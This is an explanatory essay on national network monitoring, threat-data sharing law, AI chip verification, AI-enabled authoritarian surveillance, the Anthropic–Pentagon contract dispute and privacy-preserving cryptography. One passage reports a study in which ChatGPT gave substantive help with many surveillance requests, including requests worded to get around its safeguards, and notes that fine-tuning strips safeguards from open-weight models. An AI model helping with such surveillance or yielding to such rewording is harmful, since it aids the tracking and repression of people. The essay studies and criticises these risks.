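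The provider can now guess at the couple's health, faith and politics. One clue proves little, but several together can be strong evidence. Suppose one household in 50 is having fertility treatment, and each of three clues is ten times as common in those households as in others. If the clues are independent, each one multiplies the odds of treatment by ten. Seeing all three therefore raises the odds from 1:49 to 1,000:49, or from a 2 percent probability to 95 percent.

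Clues are rarely independent. A nurse who works for the clinic from home might produce all three clues, so the provider's guess could be wrong as well as intrusive. An analyst could draw similar inferences from the phone records the NSA once collected in bulk.

A defender who only wants to block known threats doesn't need this history. Software can compare each lookup with a list of malicious sites and discard the lookups that don't match. The couple can also encrypt their lookups, but the company that answers them will still see the site names.

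### What EINSTEIN achieved

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) monitors traffic entering and leaving civilian federal agencies with a system called EINSTEIN. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the system's growth in *Federal Information Security*. EINSTEIN began collecting traffic summaries in 2003, and in 2009 it began comparing traffic with patterns from known attacks, called "signatures." Since 2013, internet providers have also used information from DHS, some of it classified, to block malicious traffic automatically.

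On its *EINSTEIN* page, CISA, the DHS agency that runs the system, compares the first stage to a camera that records cars at a building's entrance and the second to a watch list of suspicious cars. The camera records visitors as well as staff, and traffic from someone who opens a federal agency's website or writes to a caseworker can likewise cross the sensors.

EINSTEIN was expected to cost $5.7 billion through 2018, and its results were disappointing. GAO's *Information Security* (2016) found that it recognized only known patterns and that its signatures did not cover many common vulnerabilities. It could block malicious email but not malicious content in web traffic. All 23 agencies required to use the system sent it some traffic, but only five received the blocking service. Agencies and DHS sometimes disagreed about whether DHS had sent a warning.

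EINSTEIN may still have stopped many attacks. But DHS had no measure of the system's accuracy or effectiveness, so it could not describe the system's value. The audit is now ten years old, and DHS agreed to all nine of its recommendations.

One of the auditors' criticisms was that EINSTEIN did not compare traffic with a baseline of normal behavior, a method that can reveal attacks nobody has seen before. This criticism is hard to reconcile with privacy, because building a baseline requires the defender to keep records of normal behavior. Such records are harmless for a web server, but for one employee's laptop they show that person's working habits.

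A second DHS program keeps more of the detail inside each agency. Its tools monitor devices and users there, and the plan was to send only summary data to a central federal dashboard. DHS could then see that an agency had 300 unrepaired computers without learning who used them.

### Sharing threat data

A company that detects an attack can help others block it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share threat information with each other or the government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes the automated program that grew out of the act. A participant sends the Department of Homeland Security an "indicator," such as the address of a malicious website, and a server passes it to the other participants' security equipment. Most of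 the indicators come from government agencies.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that the law had "positively contributed" to sharing. The evidence is mainly the policies agencies adopted and estimates of how many indicators they shared. It includes no count of attacks the sharing prevented.

#### The privacy rules

The law protects data sharing only if someone first reviews the data, manually or automatically, to remove personal information, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025). Recent inspector general reviews have found no personal information shared in violation of the law.

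The rule allows companies to share some personal data. Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it's too late* quotes the official guidelines, which tell companies to remove information they know to be personal if it "is not directly related to a cybersecurity threat." If a criminal hijacks a teacher's email account and sends viruses from it, her address is directly related to the threat, so a company could share it.

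The statute also lets agencies use the shared data for some purposes beyond network defense, such as responding to a specific threat of death or investigating espionage. Someone who suspects misuse has few ways to find out, because the law exempts shared information from public-records requests. According to Wiley Connect's *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion*, the law also permits certain network monitoring despite other laws, including state laws, and companies could face expensive lawsuits without that permission. Those lawsuits would burden defenders, but they are also one of the few ways a person can challenge excessive monitoring.

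#### A law on short extensions

The sharing law has lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). A temporary funding bill then extended both the law and EINSTEIN to 11 December 2026, according to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026).

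These lapses offer a rough test of whether the legal protections matter. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat data, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from joining. His impression is weak evidence, because the lapses were short and companies could expect Congress to restore the law.

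Business groups disagree. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a letter in which 35 of them argued that AI has made fast sharing more urgent and that sharing quickly depends on legal certainty. Their members also benefit from protection against lawsuits.

The House included a ten-year renewal in its defense bill, but the Senate's version has none. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if Congress also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to past efforts by CISA, the agency that runs EINSTEIN, to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that these efforts infringed free speech. Paul's critics say he is confusing the agency with the law, which has the same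 initials. But as in the dispute over Section 702, distrust of the officials has delayed renewal more than any finding about the program.

#### Why AI makes the rules harder to apply

Daniel wants Congress to update the law's definitions for AI, for example to cover "distillation attacks," in which someone copies a model by collecting its answers. OpenAI wants the government to lead a real-time hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others could share threat information.

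Both ideas could help, because an attacker who loses an account at one AI company can open one at another. They would also change what companies share. A bank's evidence of an attack may be a malicious web address, while an AI company's is often a user's account and what that user wrote. The account is directly related to the suspected threat, so the current rule on personal data would do little to protect a wrongly suspected user.

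### Monitoring the computers that run AI

Some researchers propose monitoring the computing power used for AI models. A cloud provider, which rents out computers, could verify its customers' identities and report unusually large jobs. Chips could also transmit data about themselves.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several such designs. A chip could produce a verifiable report of how much computing a customer used to train a model, prove its location to help enforce export controls, or refuse to run without a valid cryptographic license.

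Location checks on chips can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometers of the server by cable.

The strongest argument for these measures is that they affect few people. High-end AI chips for data centers made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023. A cloud provider can also spot the largest training runs from its billing records alone. An American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the training takes

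10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. No provider needs to read a customer's files to notice that.

Misuse by individuals is much harder to detect in this way. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) notes that a few dozen training examples can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model within minutes, and that small models run on ordinary computers. Gomes favors chips that prove what they are running, with limits on computing for those that don't. He also warns that restrictions alone push users toward smuggled chips and unmonitored providers. To catch a person misusing a small model at home, a government would have to extend monitoring from a few companies to consumer devices.

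O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that careless designs could increase government surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. Licensing is the clearest example. If every AI chip needed a new license each quarter, officials could disable an opposition newspaper's computers by not renewing the license, without searching its offices or reading its files. The officials in Henan stopped protesters in a similar way by turning their health codes red.

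A chip that only reports its location gives officials less power than one that runs only with their permission, but its reports can still reveal where a dissident group keeps its equipment.

### What monitoring adds to good security

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. Many of the attackers used ARTEX, the program behind the attacks on South Korean banks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's conclusion that "nearly everything" it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice." None of the weaknesses were new, but AI found them faster. A forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could turn up in minutes.

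Against these attacks, removing old keys and fixing known flaws would help an organization more than a national system that collects everyone's traffic. Fixing a flaw also stops attackers whom no monitoring system would have recognized.

However, the NCSC's judgment covers only the attacks it saw, and the main purpose of monitoring is to find intruders nobody has noticed. The threat is also changing quickly. On 1 December, the agency reported that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If AI finds flaws that a software maker doesn't know about, there is no patch to install. The NCSC's main advice was still to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours.

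Monitoring is most useful when prevention has failed. A thief with a valid password may look like an ordinary employee until the account copies a whole database. Current AI attack tools try one weakness after another, which the NCSC says makes them easy to detect, but it warns that future tools may be stealthier.

An organization can do most of this monitoring with logs of its own network, and it can delete those logs after a set period. Small hospitals and water utilities may need a contractor to do the monitoring, and that contractor would hold data from many organizations.

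A central body can also notice connections between attacks that individual victims might miss. A single internet address linked the South Korean attacks, and the banks could have shared it without revealing anything about their customers. AI companies can sometimes see an attack before its victims do, as Anthropic did with the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, uses that case to argue for more information sharing between AI companies and the government. Warning the victims would require technical details of the attack, but not a general right for officials to search users' conversations.

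Britain is now planning a larger system called Cyber Shield. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* describes it as a blueprint for AI agents that would work together to defend networks on a national scale. Its effect on privacy will depend largely on whether the agents send a central body only their alarms or also the traffic that triggered them.

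## Could defensive monitoring help a government or company take too much power?

A national body that can search a whole country's network traffic for intruders can also search it for the government's critics. Monitoring built to prevent AI misuse could therefore help a government hold on to power, or give a company power over its customers and rivals.

The evidence that monitoring helps those in power take more of it is strongest for governments that are already authoritarian. In China, police purchases of facial recognition have made protests less likely. There is no good evidence that defensive monitoring by itself has turned a democracy into a dictatorship. The most serious danger is that AI will replace the police, soldiers and analysts who might refuse an unlawful order, but this is still mostly a forecast.

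### From monitoring to repression

A government that wants to crush its opponents has to find them, preferably while there are still few of them. If AI companies already checked passports and scanned conversations for attack plans, a government could get the names of strike organizers by adding "organizing a strike" to the list of forbidden topics. Officials in democracies have already misused security data in similar ways. The FBI, for example, searched Section 702 data for protesters and journalists.

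In the past, watching everyone took too many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of about 16 million. If each resident wrote or spoke 5,000 words a day, the total would be 80 billion words. Reading them all would take 800,000 analysts, each reading 100,000 words a day. If an AI model could read them for 10 cents per million words, it would cost $8,000 a day. The word counts and the price are illustrative. The model would make many mistakes, but a government that wants to frighten people may not care much about false positives.

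Cheap monitoring also gives police more choice about whom to punish. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, points out that cameras could catch almost everyone speeding or jaywalking. American police could then lawfully arrest nearly anyone they chose, including the government's critics.

Finally, a government needs people to carry out its orders, and they sometimes refuse. In 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to take over parliament. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle, he pointed it at her, but he backed down after she asked whether he was ashamed. Tokson argues that an automated force would have felt no shame and would have followed orders.

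*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, which restrains governments in two ways. If a government harms its population too badly, soldiers drawn from that population may overthrow it or let others do so. Individual officers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. AI could weaken both restraints, and it might let a government stop protests before they grow large enough to matter.

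American officials have legal as well as moral reasons to refuse illegal orders. The Institute for Law & AI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* notes that the law protects officials from punishment at work if they refuse to break it, and that a later administration could prosecute those who obey. Workers can also expose abuse, as a contractor did when he revealed the NSA's bulk phone program to the public. A program with fewer human workers would have fewer people who could leak its secrets.

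Automation would remove human officials who might refuse to take part in abuse, but they are not a reliable safeguard. Officials in Henan turned protesters' health codes red, and a German health office faked an infection for the police.

Researchers disagree about how far this has already gone. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly describing a possible future. Friend, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism*, argue that city-wide face recognition and "pre-crime" software already make decisions automatically, without a human in the loop, and that this strengthens authoritarian power in many countries. The evidence for each step looks roughly like this:

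| Step | Already observed | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring identifies opponents | Searches for protesters and journalists in security data | Routine use of AI-misuse monitoring for this purpose |
| AI makes it cheap to watch everyone | Police networks of thousands of AI-equipped cameras | Analysis of nearly everything people say and do |
| Automation removes people who might refuse | Less police hiring after Chinese forces buy AI | Security forces that need almost no human staff |

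### How facial recognition affected protests in China

The best statistical evidence comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They collected news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. They combined these with government contracts that showed when each prefecture's police had bought facial recognition.

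When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure normally varies), police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced unrest, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. When protests are occurring elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people protest in a particular place. The researchers estimated how much unrest the weather would normally produce, and then checked whether it produced less where police already had more AI. In their basic model,

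effect of protest-friendly weather = 0.918 − 0.227 × (police AI),

where police AI is the number of standard deviations above the average. The effect is 0.918 in an average prefecture and 0.691 in one with a standard deviation more AI, which is a quarter lower. Where police had accumulated both AI and cameras, the same increase cut the effect by at least half.

Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which suggests that analyzing the video mattered more than recording it. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run or more modern local governments. The basic estimate is only marginally significant, though it becomes clearer after adjusting for population.

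The purchases also helped the industry grow. Two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49 percent more software, some of it for commercial customers. Such companies became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys these tools for political control can therefore help make them available to others.

Beraja and colleagues show that analysis software can make existing cameras more useful for political control, but they do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. They studied a one-party state buying tools for its police, so their results don't show what a disease-monitoring network would do in a democracy.

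Even China's surveillance system has limits. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes the protests against COVID-19 restrictions in late 2022, which surveillance did not prevent. The government soon announced its largest easing of the rules since the pandemic began. But the authorities then detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed public discussion of the protests, so the change in policy brought no lasting freedom to protest.

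### The same tools in other countries

Democracies also use these technologies against protesters and journalists. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) includes Brazil and the United Kingdom among its examples of facial recognition at protests. Its chapter on spyware, which secretly takes information from a phone, covers Poland and Greece as well as Egypt and the Gulf monarchies. Privacy International campaigns against such surveillance, and its collection of abuses can show that they happen under elected governments, but not how often monitoring leads to them.

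AI chatbots may also make surveillance systems easier to design. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) gave the free public version of ChatGPT 110 surveillance requests between March and May 2026. The requests covered seven areas, such as planning camera networks, profiling individuals and inferring private facts like someone's health. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests in plain language and with 73 of all 110, which included requests worded to get around its safeguards.

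These percentages don't show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general, because Hussain wrote the requests to explore a range of topics and counted one response to each. Some of the tasks also have legitimate uses; an airport might ask how to run facial recognition on several cameras. And a detailed answer still isn't a working system. A large government can hire engineers, so the help probably matters more to a small police force or an employer who wants to spy on staff.

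In at least one known case, a chatbot helped with political surveillance. Hussain cites an OpenAI report on accounts that the company banned in February 2025 and attributed to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media and passing information about them to the Chinese authorities.

### Do people censor themselves?

A government may not need to punish many people if the rest keep quiet. Researchers had a chance to measure this chilling effect after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013, because millions of people learned about government surveillance at the same time.

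In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney compared how often people viewed 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban," before and after the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance. Views fell by about 20 percent, and what had been a rising trend turned downward. Reading these articles was legal, so this looks like a real chilling effect, although interest in terrorism also changes with the news.

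Marthews and Tucker found a similar pattern in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries and asked people to rate how sensitive each term was. After the disclosures, searches fell most for terms that people would want to hide both from the government and from someone they knew. This makes it less likely that Penney's result was limited to Wikipedia or to terrorism.

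Both studies measured what people looked up, not whether they stopped joining groups or criticizing the government. They also measured how people reacted to surveillance that had suddenly become major news. People might get used to a permanent system, or they might become more careful as they saw others punished.

Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* predicts a much larger effect from AI. It describes systems that could notice minor offenses, identify the offender and impose a fine at once, and argues that such enforcement would also slow moral change. Same-sex relationships were once illegal in many places, and public opinion changed partly because some people broke the rules and others saw that no harm resulted. If AI had caught every couple, there might have been nobody to learn from. The essay doesn't estimate the size of this effect, but the harm it describes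 from perfect enforcement would exist even under an honest government.

A chilling effect works the same way as deterrence. People avoid doing something because they expect to be watched, whether they are planning an attack or reading about one. Publicizing a monitoring system to scare off attackers will therefore probably scare off some innocent people too.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

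If AI can replace officials who might say no, the company that supplies the AI may have to say no instead. A dispute in early 2026 tested whether a supplier can do this.

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the US Department of Defense under terms that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and the company refused.

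The department then declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with dangers such as spying and sabotage. It canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

#### What each side wanted

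Anthropic argued that domestic mass surveillance would violate individual rights and that current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal. It held that military decisions belonged to the president and the department, not to a technology company, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The department also worried that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, though Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch."

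The difference between the two contract terms could matter a great deal even if mass surveillance is already illegal. In their *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT argue that the law leaves a gap because federal statutes don't stop agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. Suppose an agency buys the location records of 100 million phones and asks an AI model to list everyone who attended protests in two or more cities. Most people would call that mass surveillance, but the agency might well call it a lawful use.

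#### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had acted under two different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic," not because it had reason to expect sabotage, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

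On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority read the law as covering anyone who might alter a product so that it fails to work, even with good intentions. It accepted that Anthropic had no kill switch but noted that the company shapes Claude's behavior every time it trains a new version. It also rejected the free-speech claim, concluding that the department had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's views on AI regulation.

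The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law concerned deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces the limits in its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

Anthropic never agreed to drop its limit, but its refusal applied only to Claude. The department could look for another supplier, and the next company now knows that refusing may be expensive, since Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Unless a court reverses the September ruling, an AI company that depends heavily on government business will find it hard to hold a similar limit.

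### Should a private company hold that limit?

A supplier that refuses to help a government can protect people in much the same way as a soldier who refuses an order. Anthropic objected before any surveillance of the disputed kind had come to light, whereas a court will usually hear a case only if someone can show that the government has harmed them. The dispute also made the public aware of the issue.

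Still, Anthropic is an unelected company that could drop the limit whenever it chose, and it had already loosened some of its other terms for national security customers. A different company might refuse for worse reasons, such as protecting a business partner from investigation. The Pentagon is reasonably concerned about depending on a supplier that can change its product, even if one thinks it chose the wrong response.

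Congress could settle the matter better by passing a law on what agencies may do with purchased data. Such a law would bind every supplier, and voters could hold legislators responsible for it. A contract limit would still help as a second safeguard, because officials sometimes ignore the law, as they did in Mainz.

AI companies could also become too powerful. Suppose one company's security agents protect most of a country's banks, hospitals and ministries. The agents need access to internal files and messages to find intruders. The company could learn about its rivals' plans or a minister's private troubles, and it could threaten to withdraw protection from anyone who tried to regulate it. Competitors, courts and employees who might leak would make this harder, though a company that automates its own work will have fewer such employees. No AI company is known to have used defensive monitoring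 to gain political power this way.

A government may find it easier to use a powerful company than to build its own system. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off all users of two models to comply with a government order, months after refusing the Pentagon's contract term. A company that holds a lot of information about its users can resist some demands but may have no legal way to resist others.

### Reasons to be less worried

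Several democracies have had strong monitoring powers for decades and stayed democratic. Since 2001, American voters have voted the president's party out of the White House four times, and British voters changed the governing party in 2010 and 2024. Congress ended the bulk phone records program, and Israel's Supreme Court restricted phone tracking. This is good evidence that a democracy can survive extensive surveillance while its courts, legislature and press remain independent.

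Elections went on as usual in the 1950s and 1960s while the FBI opened mail, tapped phones and used informants to track alleged communists, but that does not mean the surveillance was harmless. Such surveillance relied on large human staffs, so its record is weaker evidence about automated systems.

Many of the worst dictatorships needed little technology. Stalin's government killed and imprisoned millions of people with informers and paper files. Rejecting sewage monitoring or network sensors will not protect a democracy from such a ruler. A vast surveillance system may also fail to save a dictatorship. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig despite the Stasi, and the security forces did not stop them. The East German government lost power within months. Its fall is reassuring about surveillance alone, but it also supports the worry about automation, because the outcome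 depended on people in the security forces holding back.

The most important counterargument is that a catastrophe would also endanger liberty. Congress passed the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Israel used a counterterrorism tool on its own population within weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic's arrival. An engineered pathogen that killed millions could lead to much harsher measures. Partly for this reason, Bostrom argues for building surveillance carefully in a calm period.

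A simple calculation shows what the argument requires. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe, *q* the chance that it would lead to lasting authoritarian rule, and *r* the share of catastrophes that monitoring would prevent. Let *h* be the extra chance of authoritarian rule that the monitoring itself creates. As a rough approximation, monitoring makes authoritarian rule less likely overall only if

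p × q × r > h.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe over twenty years and a 30 percent chance that it would end democracy, and suppose monitoring would prevent a fifth of such catastrophes. Monitoring would then lower the chance of losing democracy to a catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006). This benefit has to be weighed against the added chance that someone uses the monitoring itself to end democracy. Nobody knows the real numbers, but both the benefit and the risk will differ greatly from one measure to another. Pooled sewage sampling adds almost no risk, because a ruler cannot use it to find opponents. A system that links everyone's conversations to their passports could plausibly add more than 0.6 percentage points, and it would have to prevent many more catastrophes to make up for it.

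## Can the same protection be had with less surveillance?

A monitoring system is dangerous because of what its operators can learn from it and whom they can exclude. Engineers can sometimes reduce both dangers without giving up the protection. One way is to limit what the monitoring reveals. Another is to replace it with protection that needs no information about people, such as clean indoor air or patched software.

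Cryptography can already show that a website visitor is an adult, or that a DNA order matches no listed hazard, while revealing little else. But somebody still decides what the system checks and who may use it, and a new law can change both. Protection that needs no personal data avoids this problem, but it can take years to spread and does little to stop someone planning a shooting.

### Revealing only the answer

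A bomb-sniffing dog can check a bag for explosives without revealing what else is in it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the dog as an example of structured transparency, the safeguard that Bostrom suggested. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may learn what, when they may learn it, and how they may use it.

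Most ID checks fall well short of this. A woman who shows her driver's license at a bar to prove her age also reveals her name and address, because the card bundles them together. If the doorman copies the card, she can't control what he does with the copy. The bar's owner could appoint an inspector to watch the doorman, but the inspector would see the cards too, and then somebody would have to watch the inspector. Trask and colleagues think cryptography can often solve the bundling and oversight problems, but they don't think anyone can truly solve the copying problem.

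Suppose ten hospitals want to tell a health agency how many patients with severe pneumonia they have in total, without revealing their separate figures. The framework that Trask and colleagues propose has five parts:

- Input privacy means that the computer adding the figures cannot read them.
- Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from the total to one hospital or patient.
- Input verification lets the agency confirm that the figures came from real hospitals.
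- Output verification lets everyone confirm that the computer added them correctly.
- Flow governance determines who can change these rules.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, takes a lot of computing even for simple tasks. Spreading the calculation over several computers takes less computing, but the computers must exchange many more messages.

The same methods could help outsiders check a monitoring system. According to *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), small organizations could audit information they cannot see. A civil liberties group might, for instance, confirm that a content scanner searches only for approved images without receiving them.

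### Proving one fact without a name

An anonymous credential proves one fact about a person without revealing who they are. Suppose Ana wants to enter a website for adults:

1. A government office checks her ID once and sends her phone a signed statement that she is over 18.
2. The website asks for proof of age.
3. Her phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid statement, but does not send the statement.
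4. The website checks the proof and lets her in without learning her name or birth date.

Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof, because the website learns nothing except that the claim is true. In the traditional version, the website sends a series of random challenges. If someone without a valid statement had a one-in-two chance of answering each challenge correctly, their chance of passing 20 in a row would be 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Newer versions fit the whole exchange into one message.

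The technique is only beginning to reach the public. In *Digital identity wallets* (December 2025), the EU's data protection supervisor wrote that anonymous credentials were not new but had not yet been widely adopted. The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* now offers a design and open-source software that member states can adapt, and seven countries, including France, Italy and Spain, are piloting it in 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that within days of the prototype's debut in April, a video showed how to bypass it in under two minutes, and the Commission released a patch.

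How much information the tool still leaks depends on the version. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* that the design recommended zero-knowledge proofs but required only a weaker method. Under that method, Ana's phone receives a batch of single-use tokens. Two websites cannot tell from the tokens that they have seen the same person, but the office that issued the tokens can if the websites cooperate with it. In August 2026 the Commission made zero-knowledge proofs mandatory, which answers part of the objection, but the design still allows a plain credential as a fallback. That month the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reported that the zero-knowledge feature worked only in a closed demonstration version.

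Even a perfect proof does not help someone without an ID document or suitable phone. EDRi adds that the design lets one organization both issue the credentials and run the app, which would make it easier for that organization to see how people use their credentials.

#### Banning someone without knowing who they are

To enforce a ban, an AI company has to recognize the banned person if they return. Proof of adulthood does not make this possible, but the company does not necessarily need the person's name.

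Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed credentials that show a user is a real person and not an AI, without revealing any personal information. If each person can get only one, the credential can also support bans. Ben's phone could calculate a code for each service he uses:

code = hash(Ben's secret number, name of the service).

A hash, like the calculation in the contact-tracing apps, is practically impossible to reverse. Ben would have the same code whenever he returned to the same AI company, so the company could ban that code. He would have a different code at a rival company, so the two companies could not combine their records of him.

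This design gives up attribution. If Ben used the AI to attack a bank, the police could not get his name from the code. The ban would not apply at the rival, either. An anonymous user can still give himself away, as the suspected attacker in the South Korean bank case did by putting his age and education into a chat.

The issuer also needs a way to stop Ben from collecting ten credentials. It might check a national ID register or use biometrics. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later design study, describes a scheme that uses iris patterns. This moves the sensitive check from the AI company to the issuer. OpenAI and Anthropic still ask for a physical document in their own identity checks.

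### Checking a DNA order against a secret list

SecureDNA is a screening system that a nonprofit foundation launched in late 2022. It compares DNA orders with a list of hazards without showing the order to whoever runs the list, and without showing the list to the supplier. The method resembles this toy example, in which the software has turned a fragment of the order into the number 5 and the system's secret key is "square it":

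1. The supplier disguises the 5 by cubing it, and sends the result, 125, to the key servers.
2. The servers square 125 and return 15,625. They never see the 5.
3. The supplier undoes its disguise by taking the cube root, which gives 25.
4. The database holds every hazard in the same scrambled form. If it contains 25, the fragment matches a hazard.

Anyone could guess the key in this example. The real system uses a kind of arithmetic in which guessing is practically impossible.

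The supplier still knows what the customer ordered and where to ship it, so the order is hidden only from the screening service. A laboratory that uses a benchtop synthesizer gains more privacy, because no outside company sees its work.

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano et al., 2025), an independent review, found a weakness in how the system's computers confirmed each other's identity. The developers fixed it in a later version. They also told the reviewers that they rely partly on watching for unusual behavior, using software the reviewers had not seen. Private screening therefore needs some monitoring of its own.

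SecureDNA is in use and is free for suppliers, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Checking customers costs more. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) cites a study in which this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known DNA providers have publicly identifiable screening of any kind.

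Government rules can also require companies to collect the personal data that the cryptography leaves out. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must verify their customers and must keep records for eight years, a step that earlier guidance only recommended. Screening services must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so even a service designed to receive as little information as possible would need some information about those orders.

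IFP supports a credential that a researcher could earn once and use with every DNA supplier and AI company, which would spare honest biologists repeated checks. But IFP also hopes the system would reveal suspicious activity across suppliers, which would require someone to link a researcher's orders together. An anonymous credential prevents that linking, so the designers would have to choose how much anonymity to give up for better detection.

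### Splitting the key

Suppose an AI company encrypts its stored conversations and splits the key among itself, a court and a privacy regulator, so that none of them can search the archive alone.

The standard method, called Shamir secret sharing, hides the key in a line on a graph. If the key is 42, the company might draw the line

y = 42 + 7x

and hand out the points at x = 1, 2 and 3. Their heights are 49, 56 and 63. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it starts at 42. One holder learns nothing, because lines from every possible starting height pass through a single point. Using a parabola instead of a line makes it necessary for three holders to cooperate.

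The benefit depends on whether the holders judge requests independently. If each of three holders would approve 10 percent of improper requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would approve 0.1 percent (0.1³). If they all trusted the same false statement from the police, the figure would still be 10 percent. In Mainz, two parties had to unlock the bar's guest list, but the police got it because one of those parties deceived the other.

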